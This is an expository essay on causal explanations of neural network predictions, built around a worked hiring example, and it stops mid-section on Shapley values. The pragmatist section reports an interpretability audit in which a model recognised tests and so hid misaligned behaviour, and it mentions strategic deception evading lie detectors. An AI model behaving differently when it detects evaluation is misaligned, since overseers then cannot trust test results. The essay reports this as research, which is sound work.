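# Causal explanations of neural network predictions and when they hold outside the model

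## What it means to explain a prediction causally

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image, a text or a row of numbers, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps, called weights, are set by training, which adjusts them example by example until the outputs fit the examples well. A person who reads the weights learns very little about why the network gave a particular output, so researchers have developed methods for explaining outputs after the fact. Many of these methods are causal in the sense that the researcher changes something and observes how the output changes. The researcher may change part of the input, a property that people recognize in the input (such as the politeness of a letter), or a value inside the network.

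A causal explanation of a prediction can be correct about the network but wrong about the world. For example, a hiring model's score for an applicant may rise when the applicant's public code activity rises, even though posting more code doesn't make someone a better programmer. The terms for distinguishing the two come mostly from causal inference, a branch of statistics that the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop.

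After training, the weights no longer change, so the network is a fixed function $f$ that returns the prediction $f(x)$ for an input $x$. (If a program picks its output at random, as chatbots usually do, $f$ can stand for the probabilities it draws from.) The outcome $Y$ is the real-world quantity that the network is meant to predict. A claim about the model concerns only how $f(x)$ responds to a change, while a claim about the world concerns how $Y$, or some other real-world quantity, would respond.

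### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Suppose a company hires programmers and wants to predict their skill, $Y$. Each application form has two numbers on it: the applicant's amount of training, $C$, and level of public code activity, $E$. Suppose also that the world works as follows, with every quantity measured from the average applicant:

$$C = N_C, \qquad Y = C + N_Y, \qquad E = Y + N_E$$

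The three $N$ terms are independent standard normal noise. Training builds skill, so $C$ is a cause variable, an input that helps cause the outcome. Skilled people publish more code, so $E$ is an effect variable, an input that the outcome helps cause.

Equations of this kind make up a structural causal model. Each one gives a variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects it. The right side of each equation determines the left. The last equation can be rearranged as $Y = E - N_E$, but a reader could then think that code activity produces skill. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, makes this point with a disease and its symptom, and recommends drawing arrows next to the equations to prevent the misreading. Here the arrows are $C \rightarrow Y \rightarrow E$. Pearl notes that the strong assumptions lie in the missing arrows.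 An arrow only allows for an influence, of whatever size, while leaving out the arrow from $E$ to $Y$ assumes that the influence is exactly zero. The model also assumes that the noise terms are independent. If ambition led people both to train more and to become skilled in other ways, $N_C$ and $N_Y$ would vary together, and ambition would be a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together beyond any effect of one on the other.

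Pearl calls a system of equations structural when each equation still holds when any of the others is changed. This property makes it possible to define an intervention. To compute the effect of $do(X = x)$, we replace the equation for $X$ with $X = x$ and leave the rest alone. Under $do(E = 5)$, the applicant model becomes $C = N_C$, $Y = C + N_Y$, $E = 5$. Skill does not change, because its equation does not contain $E$. Under $do(C = 1)$, average skill moves from 0 to 1, and average code activity changes with it.

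Observing a high value of $E$ is different from setting $E$ to a high value. The covariance of $E$ and $Y$ is 2 and the variance of $E$ is 3, so applicants who happen to have one more unit of code activity have on average 2/3 of a unit more skill. An employer can use this association when hiring, but raising someone's code activity would not make them more skilled. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) gives the familiar example of a barometer, whose reading predicts the weather without causing it.

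### Counterfactuals in three steps

The interventions defined so far concern applicants in general, whereas a counterfactual concerns one applicant. For example, would this applicant have been more skilled with more training? Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, computes the answer in three steps: inferring the noise (which he calls abduction), intervening (action) and recomputing (prediction).

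Suppose an applicant, Dana, has $C = 1$ and $E = 3$, and a work test has put Dana's skill at $Y = 2$. The equations then give $N_Y = 1$ and $N_E = 1$, which represent Dana's background conditions, such as talent, luck and a liking for publishing. If we set $C = 2$ and run the equations again with the same noise, skill becomes $2 + 1 = 3$ and code activity becomes $3 + 1 = 4$. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes this as the standard method, in which the actual and imagined worlds share their background conditions and differ only because one of the laws was altered.

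Without the work test, Dana's form reveals only that $N_Y + N_E = 2$. The two noises have equal variance, so the best guess is 1 for each, with a variance of 1/2 left over. Dana's expected skill is 2, and with the extra training it would have been 3. For linear models there is a shortcut, which Pearl, in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, states as a theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{X=x} \mid \text{evidence}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{evidence}] + \tau\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{evidence}])$$

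The left side is the expected value of $Y$ if $X had been $x$, given what we observed, and $\tau$ is the total effect of one unit of $X$ on $Y$. For Dana, the expected value is $2 + 1 \times (2 - 1) = 3$, as before.

In a linear model, the same change has the same effect on everyone, which makes counterfactuals look easier than they are. Pearl's *Sufficient Causes* includes a game in which a player bets a dollar on a fair coin. Either guess wins half the time, so the choice of guess has no effect on the odds, and playing more rounds would not reveal one. Yet a player who has just won can be certain that the other guess would have lost. This conclusion depends on the rule connecting guess, coin and payout and on evidence of how this coin fell, neither of which is in the table of odds.

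### Association, intervention, counterfactual

These three kinds of question form a hierarchy, which Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sets out with a symbol for each level. Applied to job applicants it looks like this:

| Level | Expression | A question about applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y \mid x)$ | How skilled, typically, are people with a lot of public code? |
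| Intervention | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | How skilled would people be if the company trained them all for another year? |
| Counterfactual | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | This applicant had little training and turned out unskilled. Would more training have changed that? |

Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Pearl illustrates the step from association to intervention with the question of what would happen if a shop doubled a price. The shop's sales records may include earlier price rises, but those happened for other reasons and in market conditions that may not recur. He illustrates the next step, from intervention to counterfactuals, with a drug trial. The trial shows how the drug changes recovery rates, but nobody can go back and see what would have happened to the treated patients without it. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*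 (2023) relates the hierarchy to the three-step procedure. Counterfactuals require all three steps, while omitting the intervention step yields associations and omitting the inference about noise yields the effects of interventions.

Pearl's 2018 paper also argued that the learning machines of the time were limited to the level of association. The hierarchy does not depend on that claim, because it concerns what can be determined from a given body of information, regardless of who or what does the reasoning.

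### Why causal claims about a network are easy to test

In most sciences, a structural causal model is a conjecture. Epidemiologists cannot look up the equation that links smoking to a particular patient's lungs, or observe how the same patient would have fared without smoking. A neural network's equations, by contrast, are known. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) prove that a feedforward network, in which computation runs from input to output without loops, is a structural causal model. Each layer is a set of functions of the layer before, and randomness enters only through the inputs. Substituting each layer into the next removes the hidden layers and leaves a model with just the inputs and the output.

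An experimenter with access to the network can set any input or internal value, rerun the computation, and observe the result. This lets them answer questions at all three of Pearl's levels. Counterfactuals usually require inferring the noise first, but that step is unnecessary here because the recorded input determines everything else that happens. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe networks as closed, deterministic systems in which the causal relations between all the components are known, and they count even feeding in an input as an intervention.

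Their example is a small network that adds three numbers. Someone conjectures that it adds the first two, stores that sum at a certain place inside, and then adds the third. Given 1, 3 and 5, the network returns 9, and the stored sum should be 4. Given 4, 5 and 6, it returns 15, and the stored sum should be 9. To test the conjecture, the experimenter copies the value at the suspected place from the second run into the first. If the conjecture is right, the output must be $9 + 5 = 14$, and any other output counts against it. An economist cannot test a theory of inflation with an experiment like this.

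A network that is easy to test can still be hard to understand. The same researchers point out that anyone can follow a network's arithmetic line by line, but that this won't show whether the network treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. A network also has far more internal values, and combinations of them, than anyone could try, and people who can reach a commercial model only through its public interface can set its inputs but not its internal values. Within those limits, an experiment can usually settle a dispute about what a network's output depends on.

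*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses separate symbols for a feature of a real object and for the number that a user feeds to the algorithm. The two are ordinarily equal because the user copies one from the other. But if someone intervenes on the input by typing 4 into the form when Dana's true code activity is 3, nothing about Dana changes. The paper aims to settle a dispute over Shapley values, a way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, but the distinction applies more generally. To compute how the output changes when someone sets an input, the only causal fact one needs is that inputs cause outputs, so the causal relationships among the applicants' real features are irrelevant.

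That irrelevance makes the test easy, and it also limits what the test can show.

### What the prediction leaves open about the outcome

Return to the company, which has records of many past applicants and their measured skill, and trains a network to predict skill with the smallest mean squared error. The best possible predictor is the average skill of people with a given $C$ and $E$. Knowing $C$ alone, one would guess that skill equals $C$, with an error variance of 1. Code activity is a second reading of skill, also with an error variance of 1. The two readings are equally precise and their errors are independent, so the best guess is their plain average:

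$$f(C, E) = 0.5\,C + 0.5\,E$$

Least squares gives the same result. For $f = aC + bE$, the error $Y - f$ must be uncorrelated with both inputs. With $\mathrm{Var}(C) = 1$, $\mathrm{Var}(E) = 3$, $\mathrm{Cov}(C,E) = 1$, $\mathrm{Cov}(C,Y) = 1$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(E,Y) = 2$, this requires $a + b = 1$ and $a + 3b = 2$, so both weights are 0.5. The mean squared error is 0.5. Dropping code activity from the form would double it to 1, so a network trained for accuracy will end up using $E$. We assume the network has learned this $f$ exactly.

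Nothing has gone wrong at this point. Doctors infer diseases from symptoms all the time. *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"* (2021), a reply to a well-known essay by the statistician Leo Breiman, considers a model that predicts $Y$ from $X$ where in fact $Y$ causes $X$, and observes that people can misread causality into any predictive model, simple or complex. Trouble starts when someone asks what one more unit of an input does, because that question has three answers:

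| What does one more unit do? | Training, $C$ | Public code activity, $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| To the prediction, with the other input held fixed | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| To the prediction, when the world responds to the change | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| To the real outcome, skill | +1 | 0 |

The top row is the claim that holds for the model in isolation. Dana's score is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$. If we increase the training input by one unit and leave code activity at 3, the score becomes 2.5. Increasing code activity by one unit instead has the same effect. Anyone with access to $f$ can check this, and it would still be true if all the company's beliefs about programmers were false.

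For the middle row, Dana takes the training. Her skill goes up by 1, which raises her code activity by 1. Both numbers on the form change, and the score rises to 3. Extra code activity doesn't change anything else on the form, so its effect stays at 0.5. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) points out that, because of this difference, a real-world quantity can affect a prediction even when the matching input does not. Suppose the company removed training from the form and predicted from code activity alone. The best predictor would then be $\tfrac{2}{3}E$, and a unit of real training would still raise the score by 2/3. The middle row is about the prediction, but it also depends on a claim about the world, that more skill leads to more code activity. That claim could be false in a different setting, even if the network stayed the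 same. Selection diagrams are one way to mark where two settings differ.

The bottom row does not involve the network. One unit of training adds one unit of skill, and code activity adds none. Someone who read the two 0.5s in the top row as effects on skill would underestimate the effect of training by half and wrongly conclude that code activity also increases skill.

"Holding code activity constant" can mean comparing applicants who happen to have the same code activity, $E$, or setting everyone's $E$ to the same value. Pearl's paper on linear models explains why the 0.5 for training describes only the first. Among applicants with equal $E$, one more unit of training goes with 0.5 more skill, because an applicant who reached the same $E$ with less training probably had more talent to begin with, which offsets half the difference. If an intervention sets $E$ instead, a unit of training adds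 a full unit of skill. Pearl attributes the confusion to a lack of notation. Statisticians had a symbol for comparing people with the same value but none for setting a value, so they used the first for both.

Could more data, or a better network, reveal that code activity does nothing for skill? Not by themselves. Imagine a second world in which publishing code brings in useful criticism, so that code activity does build skill:

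$$C = N_C, \qquad E = C + M_E, \qquad Y = 0.5\,C + 0.5\,E + M_Y$$

Let $M_E$ and $M_Y$ again be normal and independent, with variances 2 and 0.5. Every variance and covariance of $C$, $E$ and $Y$ is then the same as in the original world, and because the variables are normal, so is the whole distribution. The company would collect the same sort of records and train the same $f$, and every experiment on the network would give the same result. But in this world, a one-unit increase in code activity raises skill by 0.5. The distribution is also the same in a confounded world where an unmeasured talent $T$ replaces $N_Y$, so that $Y = C + T$ and $E = C + T + N_E$, and neither skill nor code activity affects the other. The company would need outside knowledge or an experiment on people to tell which world it is in.

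If the trained network is accurate, it does reflect associations in the world. In all three worlds, people with given values of $C$ and $E$ have an average skill of $0.5C + 0.5E$. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the phenomenon it represents. They argue that suitable methods make it possible to learn about the phenomenon, but that without added assumptions they yield only associations.

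Researchers often go further and treat explanations of a model's predictions as evidence about the underlying data. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, two popular explanation tools, and found that about 42.5% did this. Some papers, for example, used the explanations to infer what drives hotel guests' satisfaction or which phone features customers want. Wang and colleagues then ran the tools on simulated data with known relationships and checked whether the explanations got the direction and relative strength of each feature's effect right. The explanations often looked reasonable on average, but they varied widely, and some were far off even when the model predicted well. The main cause was correlation between the features. High accuracy was necessary for a trustworthy reading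 but not sufficient. This fits the applicant example, where $f$ is as accurate as any predictor can be and still gives training and code activity equal weight.

Even someone with the right causal model has to decide which intervention in the model an action corresponds to. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that the model makes testable predictions about the action only after that decision. Suppose Dana is told to raise her public code activity by one unit. She might upload some old coursework, which is $do(E = 4)$, so her score rises by 0.5 and her skill stays at 2. Or she might spend half a year building something, which is in effect training. If that amounts to one unit of $C$, her code activity still rises by one unit, but her skill rises too and her score goes up by 1. The effect of advice to applicants (called recourse in the literature) therefore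 depends on how they act on it, and so does whether the company will have to retrain its network afterwards.

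## Stating the question and the claim it can support

The question "How much does public code activity matter to Dana's score?" is too vague to have a single answer. Her code activity is 3 and its weight is 0.5, so compared with the average applicant, whose code activity is 0, she gains $0.5 \times (3 - 0) = 1.5$. People with Dana's amount of training have an average code activity of 1, and compared with them she gains only $0.5 \times (3 - 1) = 1$. For someone who cares about her skill and not her score, the answer is 0. Each answer is correct for a different version of the question, so the first task is to write down the quantity one wants.

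Statisticians call that quantity the estimand, and medical researchers have conventions for stating it. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) compares three. In the shortest, PICO, researchers state the population, the intervention, the comparator (what the intervention is compared with) and the outcome. Hernán and colleagues think this is enough to start a conversation but not to specify the estimand. They prefer to describe the randomized trial that would answer the question, including exactly what each group is supposed to do and how the results will be compared.

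Hernán and colleagues use the diabetes drug semaglutide as an example. Suppose the treatment strategy is to take the drug unless serious side effects appear. A patient who stops because of side effects has followed the strategy, while a patient who stops because he dislikes his doctor has not. The phrase "semaglutide therapy" doesn't specify this strategy, just as "raising code activity" doesn't specify whether Dana uploads old coursework or builds something new. Hernán and colleagues also separate the effect of assigning people to a treatment from the effect if everyone followed it. The effect of assignment is usually smaller when many people don't comply, but that doesn't make it a biased estimate, because the two effects are different quantities.

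The same items apply to networks. The population is the set of inputs over which an effect is averaged. The intervention is a change to an input, a concept or an internal value, with a statement of what stays fixed. The outcome is either the prediction or something in the world. For the applicant network, the population does not matter because the network is linear and responds to a given change in the same way at every input. Most networks are not linear, so the average effect over one set of inputs may poorly predict the average over another.

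### Which hypotheses the evidence leaves standing

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who study the insides of language models should state their claims in these terms. They ask researchers to specify the estimand, an intervention class (the manipulations needed to estimate it) and an equivalence class (the hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well). An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value under every hypothesis in the equivalence class, so researchers can determine its value without knowing which hypothesis is true.

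For example, the company's records fit all three worlds described earlier: the original, the one in which publishing code builds skill, and the one with a hidden talent. The records identify average skill given $C$ and $E$, which is the same in all three worlds. They don't identify the effect of code activity on skill, which is 0 in two of the worlds and 0.5 in the other.

The effect of training is 1 in all three, which looks encouraging. But consider a fourth world, in which skilled people seek out training and the training does nothing for them:

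$$Y = N_Y, \qquad C = 0.5\,Y + M_C, \qquad E = Y + N_E$$

If the independent normal noises have variances 2, 0.5 and 1, the records look exactly as before, but the effect of training is 0. The company can rule this world out only if it knows something that is not in the records, such as that people trained before they became skilled. If it also knows that nothing influences both training and skill, the effect of training is 1 in every world that remains. New kinds of experiment can also narrow the class. Joshi and colleagues compare a magnetized iron filing with an ordinary one. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet separates them.

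### Three claims about refusal

Language models refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Joshi and colleagues use this behaviour to show which claims the evidence at each of Pearl's levels supports. Let $h$ be the activations (internal values) at one layer of the model, and let $y = 1$ if the model refuses.

At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts that the model refused or answered and checks whether $h$ predicts the outcome, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. If the probe succeeds, it supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because something in an earlier layer may affect both $h$ and the refusal.

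In an intervention, the researcher replaces $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde h$, runs the rest of the network, and compares $p(y \mid do(h = \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. A difference supports the claim that changing these activations changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not establish that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the change would work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

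To answer the counterfactual question, the researcher takes one prompt $x_0$ that got a harmful answer and looks for a value $\tilde h$ such that setting $h$ to $\tilde h$ would have made the network refuse, written $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) = 1$. Finding one supports a claim about that run. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a structural model of how the network processes them.

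Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for claims about a single run, since anyone with access to the network can rerun $x_0$ with a different $h$. Counterfactual claims are hard to verify when they involve human concepts ("had the model thought the request was harmless") or go beyond that run.

A claim can go beyond its evidence in two ways. It may belong to a higher level than the evidence, as when a researcher finds that a probe can read some information from a model's activations and concludes that the model uses it. It may also be at the right level but wrongly imply that the answer is unique. Activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run into another, can show that a set of components is enough to change a behaviour. Other sets may also be enough, so the experiment doesn't justify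 calling this one "the circuit".

### How often wording outruns evidence

To estimate how common such mismatches are, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. They gave each claim one level for what its method can establish and another for its wording, and counted a gap when the wording's level was higher. Excluding one claim from conceptual analysis, which had no method level, 99 of 185 claims had a gap (53.5%, 95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The wording was one level too high in 76 claims and two levels too high in 23. Gaps were no more common in abstracts than in the rest of the papers, so lack of space is probably not the reason. The average gap rate was 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied papers.

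The figure of one half is uncertain, though. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation under human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated it. Their gap rates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and Opus 4.5, with a fixed prompt, found gaps in only 41.9% of the claims. Agreement on the level of each claim's wording was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Agreement on the annotators' confidence ratings was 0.11, close to chance, so the finding that confidence fell as gaps grew is evidence about only one annotator.

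A bigger problem is that Joshi and colleagues assign each claim a level based on its verb. They count "encodes", and even "may encode", as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can decode something. Their own checklist for authors, printed in the same appendix, puts "X encodes Y" at the level of association. A probe result worded that way therefore passes the checklist but counts as a two-level gap in the study. When they reclassified the 12 gaps that rested only on conventional wording, the rate fell to 47.0%.

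Joshi and colleagues are surely right that the gap rate is not evidence that the findings are unreliable. The disagreement between annotators supports a more modest complaint, that readers without a codebook can hardly be expected to work out the estimand from a verb. The seven models that annotated the claims had the same codebook, yet they all agreed on the level of the wording for only about a third of the claims.

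### From the model to the world

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, notes that everyone wants faithful explanations, but people disagree about whether they should be faithful to the model or to the process that generated the data. This disagreement is often behind debates about whether an explanation is "true to the model or true to the data". Freiesleben and colleagues attribute the confusion to two different goals, auditing a model and learning about a phenomenon. An auditor distrusts the model and has some standard to check it against, so it makes sense to try inputs that no real applicant would submit. A scientist who wants to learn from the model has to trust it, and should only do so after several rounds of auditing and improvement.

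The scientist also has more work to do. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a researcher, Laura, who has a network that predicts students' mathematics grades from many attributes, and who wants to know how those grades relate to grades in Portuguese. She has to:

1. write the question as a formula, here the expected mathematics grade given the Portuguese grade;
2. check that the best possible predictor, plus some stated knowledge about the data, would answer it;
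3. define the calculation that gets from the predictor to the answer;
4. estimate the result from the network she actually has and a finite set of data;
5. work out how uncertain the result is.

For the company, a question of this kind is how skilled people with a given level of code activity are on average. The network takes training into account as well, so the company has to average over it, and for that it needs to know how training varies with code activity. In its records, people with code activity $E$ have average training $E/3$, so

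$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid E] = 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}E + 0.5\,E = \tfrac{2}{3}E.$$

Averaging over all applicants' training regardless of $E$ would give $0.5E$, which correctly describes the network but doesn't answer the question. Laura's result also has errors because her network is not the best possible predictor and her data are limited. Her estimates are stable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and unstable outside that range, where she has few students. An interval that covers both errors requires assuming that the training procedure finds the best predictor on average, which she can't test.

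All this yields an association, but Freiesleben and colleagues list some situations in which a predictive model can still reveal a causal effect. One is when the other inputs account for all the confounding and include no consequences of the input in question. The company's network fails this condition for the training input because code activity is a consequence of training, so it gives an effect of 0.5 instead of 1. If the company drops code activity from the form, the best predictor becomes $f(C) = C$, which predicts less accurately but gives the correct effect of 1.

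### Can a predictive network explain anything?

Philosophers disagree about how much a network that nobody understands can help us understand a phenomenon. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle is a lack of scientific evidence for the link between the model and the phenomenon, not the network's complexity. Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reply that our poor understanding of deep networks does limit what we can understand with them.

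The applicant network supports Sullivan's view up to a point. It has only two weights and is about as transparent as a network can be, yet nobody can tell from it whether publishing code builds skill. A medical case supports the other side. Watson describes a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Doctors had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra attention lowered their risk. The prediction was accurate for patients treated that way, but could be dangerous in a hospital that used the network to decide who gets intensive care. The researchers discovered the problem by inspecting the model closely, and might otherwise never have thought to ask about the link between asthma and survival.

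Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, thinks machine learning models can produce causal explanations if people build them to do so. In double machine learning, for instance, one model predicts the treatment from the background variables and another predicts the outcome. The analyst then estimates the treatment's effect from the parts of the treatment and outcome that the models fail to predict. But someone has to supply the causal graph. Programs can generate candidate graphs from data, but the results are mixed. One method found a true arrow in 54 runs out of 100 and reversed it in 35.

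Researchers can sometimes extract a small structural causal model that behaves like an ordinary predictive network. Buijsman warns that such a model captures dependencies inside the network, which may not hold in the world. One extracted from the pneumonia model would show asthma lowering the risk of death. He therefore treats extracted models as candidate explanations, to be tested by intervening in the world. This seems right, since a candidate explanation can be useful before anyone knows whether it is true.

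### The pragmatist objection

Perhaps an explanation is good if it helps people do something, and this care about estimands is unnecessary. Google DeepMind's interpretability team defends a version of this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable and stand in for a goal nobody can yet test directly. A proxy is good if success on it would change researchers' minds about progress toward the goal.

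The DeepMind team's leading example is an audit of Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They could do this without a complete account of the model. The team also regrets how it spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. It had focused on making them reconstruct the activations more accurately, but it learned more from trying them on tasks. It had expected probes built on these features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not.

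Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. The proxy must therefore rule out explanations that would succeed on it but fail on the goal, which makes this a problem of identifiability. They cite the same failure of probes as evidence. The DeepMind team largely accepts the danger and gives its own example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. Such a detector would pass a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

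The reply shows that pragmatists rely on an assumption about generalization, but not that stating an estimand makes the assumption true. Joshi and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their framework predicts failures in advance, and with the probes, a task revealed the failure. But it is hard to choose a good proxy without knowing the estimand. Suppose the company tests its network on predicting the skill of new applicants. The network will pass in every world that fits the records, including those in which publishing code does nothing for skill. If the company wants to know whether to advise people to publish more code, a better proxy is to encourage a random half of a group to publish more and measure everyone's skill later.

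### A template for the claim

The template below combines the items Hernán and colleagues ask for with those on Joshi and colleagues' checklist. The columns show it filled in for two claims about the applicants.

| Item | A claim about the model | A claim about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Change in the score, $f$ | Change in average skill, $Y$ |
| Change made | Add one unit to the code activity input | Give people one more unit of training |
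| What stays fixed | The training input and the network's weights | Background conditions; code activity may respond |
| Population | Any completed form | People like the company's past applicants |
| Level | Intervention | Intervention |
| Evidence | Rerunning the network | Records, plus the assumptions that training precedes skill and that nothing influences both |
| Alternatives not ruled out | None for this network | A common cause, such as ambition |
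| Where it may fail | After retraining | Where training is of a different quality |
| Answer | +0.5 | +1 |

The claim in the middle column is that, in the current network, adding one unit to the code activity on any form, with training unchanged, raises the score by 0.5. The claim in the right column is that, among people like our past applicants, one more unit of training raises average skill by 1, provided that training comes before skill and nothing influences both.

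## Measuring how input features change the prediction

In a nonlinear network, the effect of one input usually depends on the values of the others, so summarizing that effect requires choosing those values. The methods below set one or more inputs to chosen values, fill in the rest, and compare average predictions. They differ mainly in how they fill in the rest.

To compare them, take an applicant, Ben, with $C = 1$ and $E = 2$. His score is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$, and the average score is 0. How much of the 1.5 comes from his training, and how much from his code activity?

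### Average causal effects

Chattopadhyay and colleagues ask what the average output would be if someone set input $x_i$ to the value $\alpha$ on every example. They subtract a baseline from this average and call the result the average causal effect:

$$\mathrm{ACE}(x_i = \alpha) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \text{baseline}_i$$

The baseline is the mean of these averages when $\alpha$ is equally likely to take any value between the input's lowest and highest. If we set code activity to 2 on every form and leave training unchanged, the average score is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. If code activity ranges from $-5$ to 5, the baseline is 0, so the effect is 1. The same calculation gives Ben's training an effect of 0.5 if its range is also symmetric around 0.

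This baseline is sensitive to outliers. If one very prolific applicant extended the range to 9, its midpoint would be 2, the baseline would be 1, and the effect of Ben's code activity would be 0, even though neither Ben nor the network had changed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow users to supply a different distribution or a fixed reference value, which seems wise for skewed data.

Running the network on the whole dataset for every value of $\alpha$ is slow, so they use a Taylor approximation:

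$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\nabla^2 f(\mu)\,\Sigma\right)$$

Here $\mu$ holds the average of every input except $x_i$, which is set to $\alpha$, and $\Sigma$ is the inputs' covariance matrix with zeros in the row and column for $x_i$. The first-order term drops out because deviations from the average cancel. The second-order term corrects for curvature. A shortcut for computing this term cut the time per calculation on a digit classifier from 3.04 seconds to 0.04. The derivation assumes a smooth network. If the network is piecewise linear, its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the correction vanishes and the formula returns the network's prediction at $\mu$.

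The method also assumes that inputs don't cause one another, although they may share a common cause. Chattopadhyay and colleagues defend this for images by noting that someone with a paintbrush could recolour one patch without changing the neighbouring pixels. The assumption fails for recurrent networks that feed each output back in as the next input. For those networks, the researchers fix the input at the chosen value, rerun the network over every training sequence, and let the later inputs change.

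The assumption holds for the boxes on the company's form but not for the applicants' real training and code activity, so an average causal effect computed this way describes only the model.

One of their experiments shows how far such a claim can be from the rule behind the data. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences whose labels depended on the first three elements, and it reached 98.94% accuracy. The average causal effect of the third element was 0, even though the labels depended on it. Replacing the third element with noise in a million test sequences changed no predictions, while replacing the first changed 1,956 and replacing the second changed 9. The network had learned to predict the labels without using the third element. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the network's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, still attributed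 part of the prediction to the third element.

### Partial dependence

The statistician Jerome Friedman's partial dependence plot is older and simpler. The analyst gives one input the same value $a$ in every row of the data, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a range of values:

$$\mathrm{PD}_i(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\!\left(a,\, x^{(k)}_{-i}\right)$$

Here $x^{(k)}_{-i}$ stands for the other inputs in row $k$. The expression estimates the same average as Chattopadhyay and colleagues' method, without the baseline or the approximation. For the applicant network, both plots are straight lines with a slope of 0.5.

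Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that this formula matches one of Pearl's for finding a real causal effect from records, known as back-door adjustment:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = a)] = \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = a, Z]\,\big]$$

If the network is close to the best possible predictor, $f(a, z)$ is close to the inner expectation. The plot then shows how the outcome would respond to an intervention, but only if the other inputs, $Z$, meet two conditions. None of them may be an effect of $X$, and together they must block every back-door path, which is a path between $X$ and $Y$ that begins with an arrow into $X$. Such a path usually runs through a common cause.

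Neither of the company's plots meets both conditions. The training plot fails because code activity is an effect of training, which is why the plot's slope is 0.5 instead of 1. The code activity plot fails because skill directly affects code activity, and no other input can block that back-door path. If publishing code builds skill instead, the only back-door path from code activity runs through training. Training is on the form, so the same slope of 0.5 for code activity is correct.

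Zhao and Hastie conclude that a causal reading requires an accurate model, a causal diagram based on knowledge of the subject, and a suitable plot. They try this on housing data from 506 areas around Boston to see how air pollution affects prices. They assume that pollution does not cause any of the other predictors, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that these predictors block the back-door paths. In the plots, prices stay nearly flat until nitric oxide concentrations reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, then drop. They leave open whether the drop is causal or the result of confounding that the predictors miss, and they describe their assumptions about the causal structure as subjective judgments.

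They also draw a separate curve for each area, which is useful when some inputs *are* effects of the one under study. In the raw data, houses farther from Boston's employment centres cost more. With the other attributes held fixed, the curves slope the other way, and people appear to pay more to live close to work. Both can be true because a central location may also lower prices indirectly, for instance through crime. The curves show only the direct effect, so reading them as the total effect would give the wrong sign.

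Accuracy alone is also not enough to establish the shape of a curve. When Zhao and Hastie plotted the effect of a car's acceleration on its fuel economy, the three learning algorithms they used produced different trends.

### Shapley values and the missing inputs

Partial dependence describes an input's effect across a dataset. To divide up one prediction, researchers often use a rule that the economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's earnings. The players join in a random order, and each receives the amount by which earnings rise when they join, averaged over all orders. When the rule is applied to a prediction, the players are the inputs, and the earnings $v(S)$ are the average prediction when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. With $n$ inputs, the share of input $i$ is

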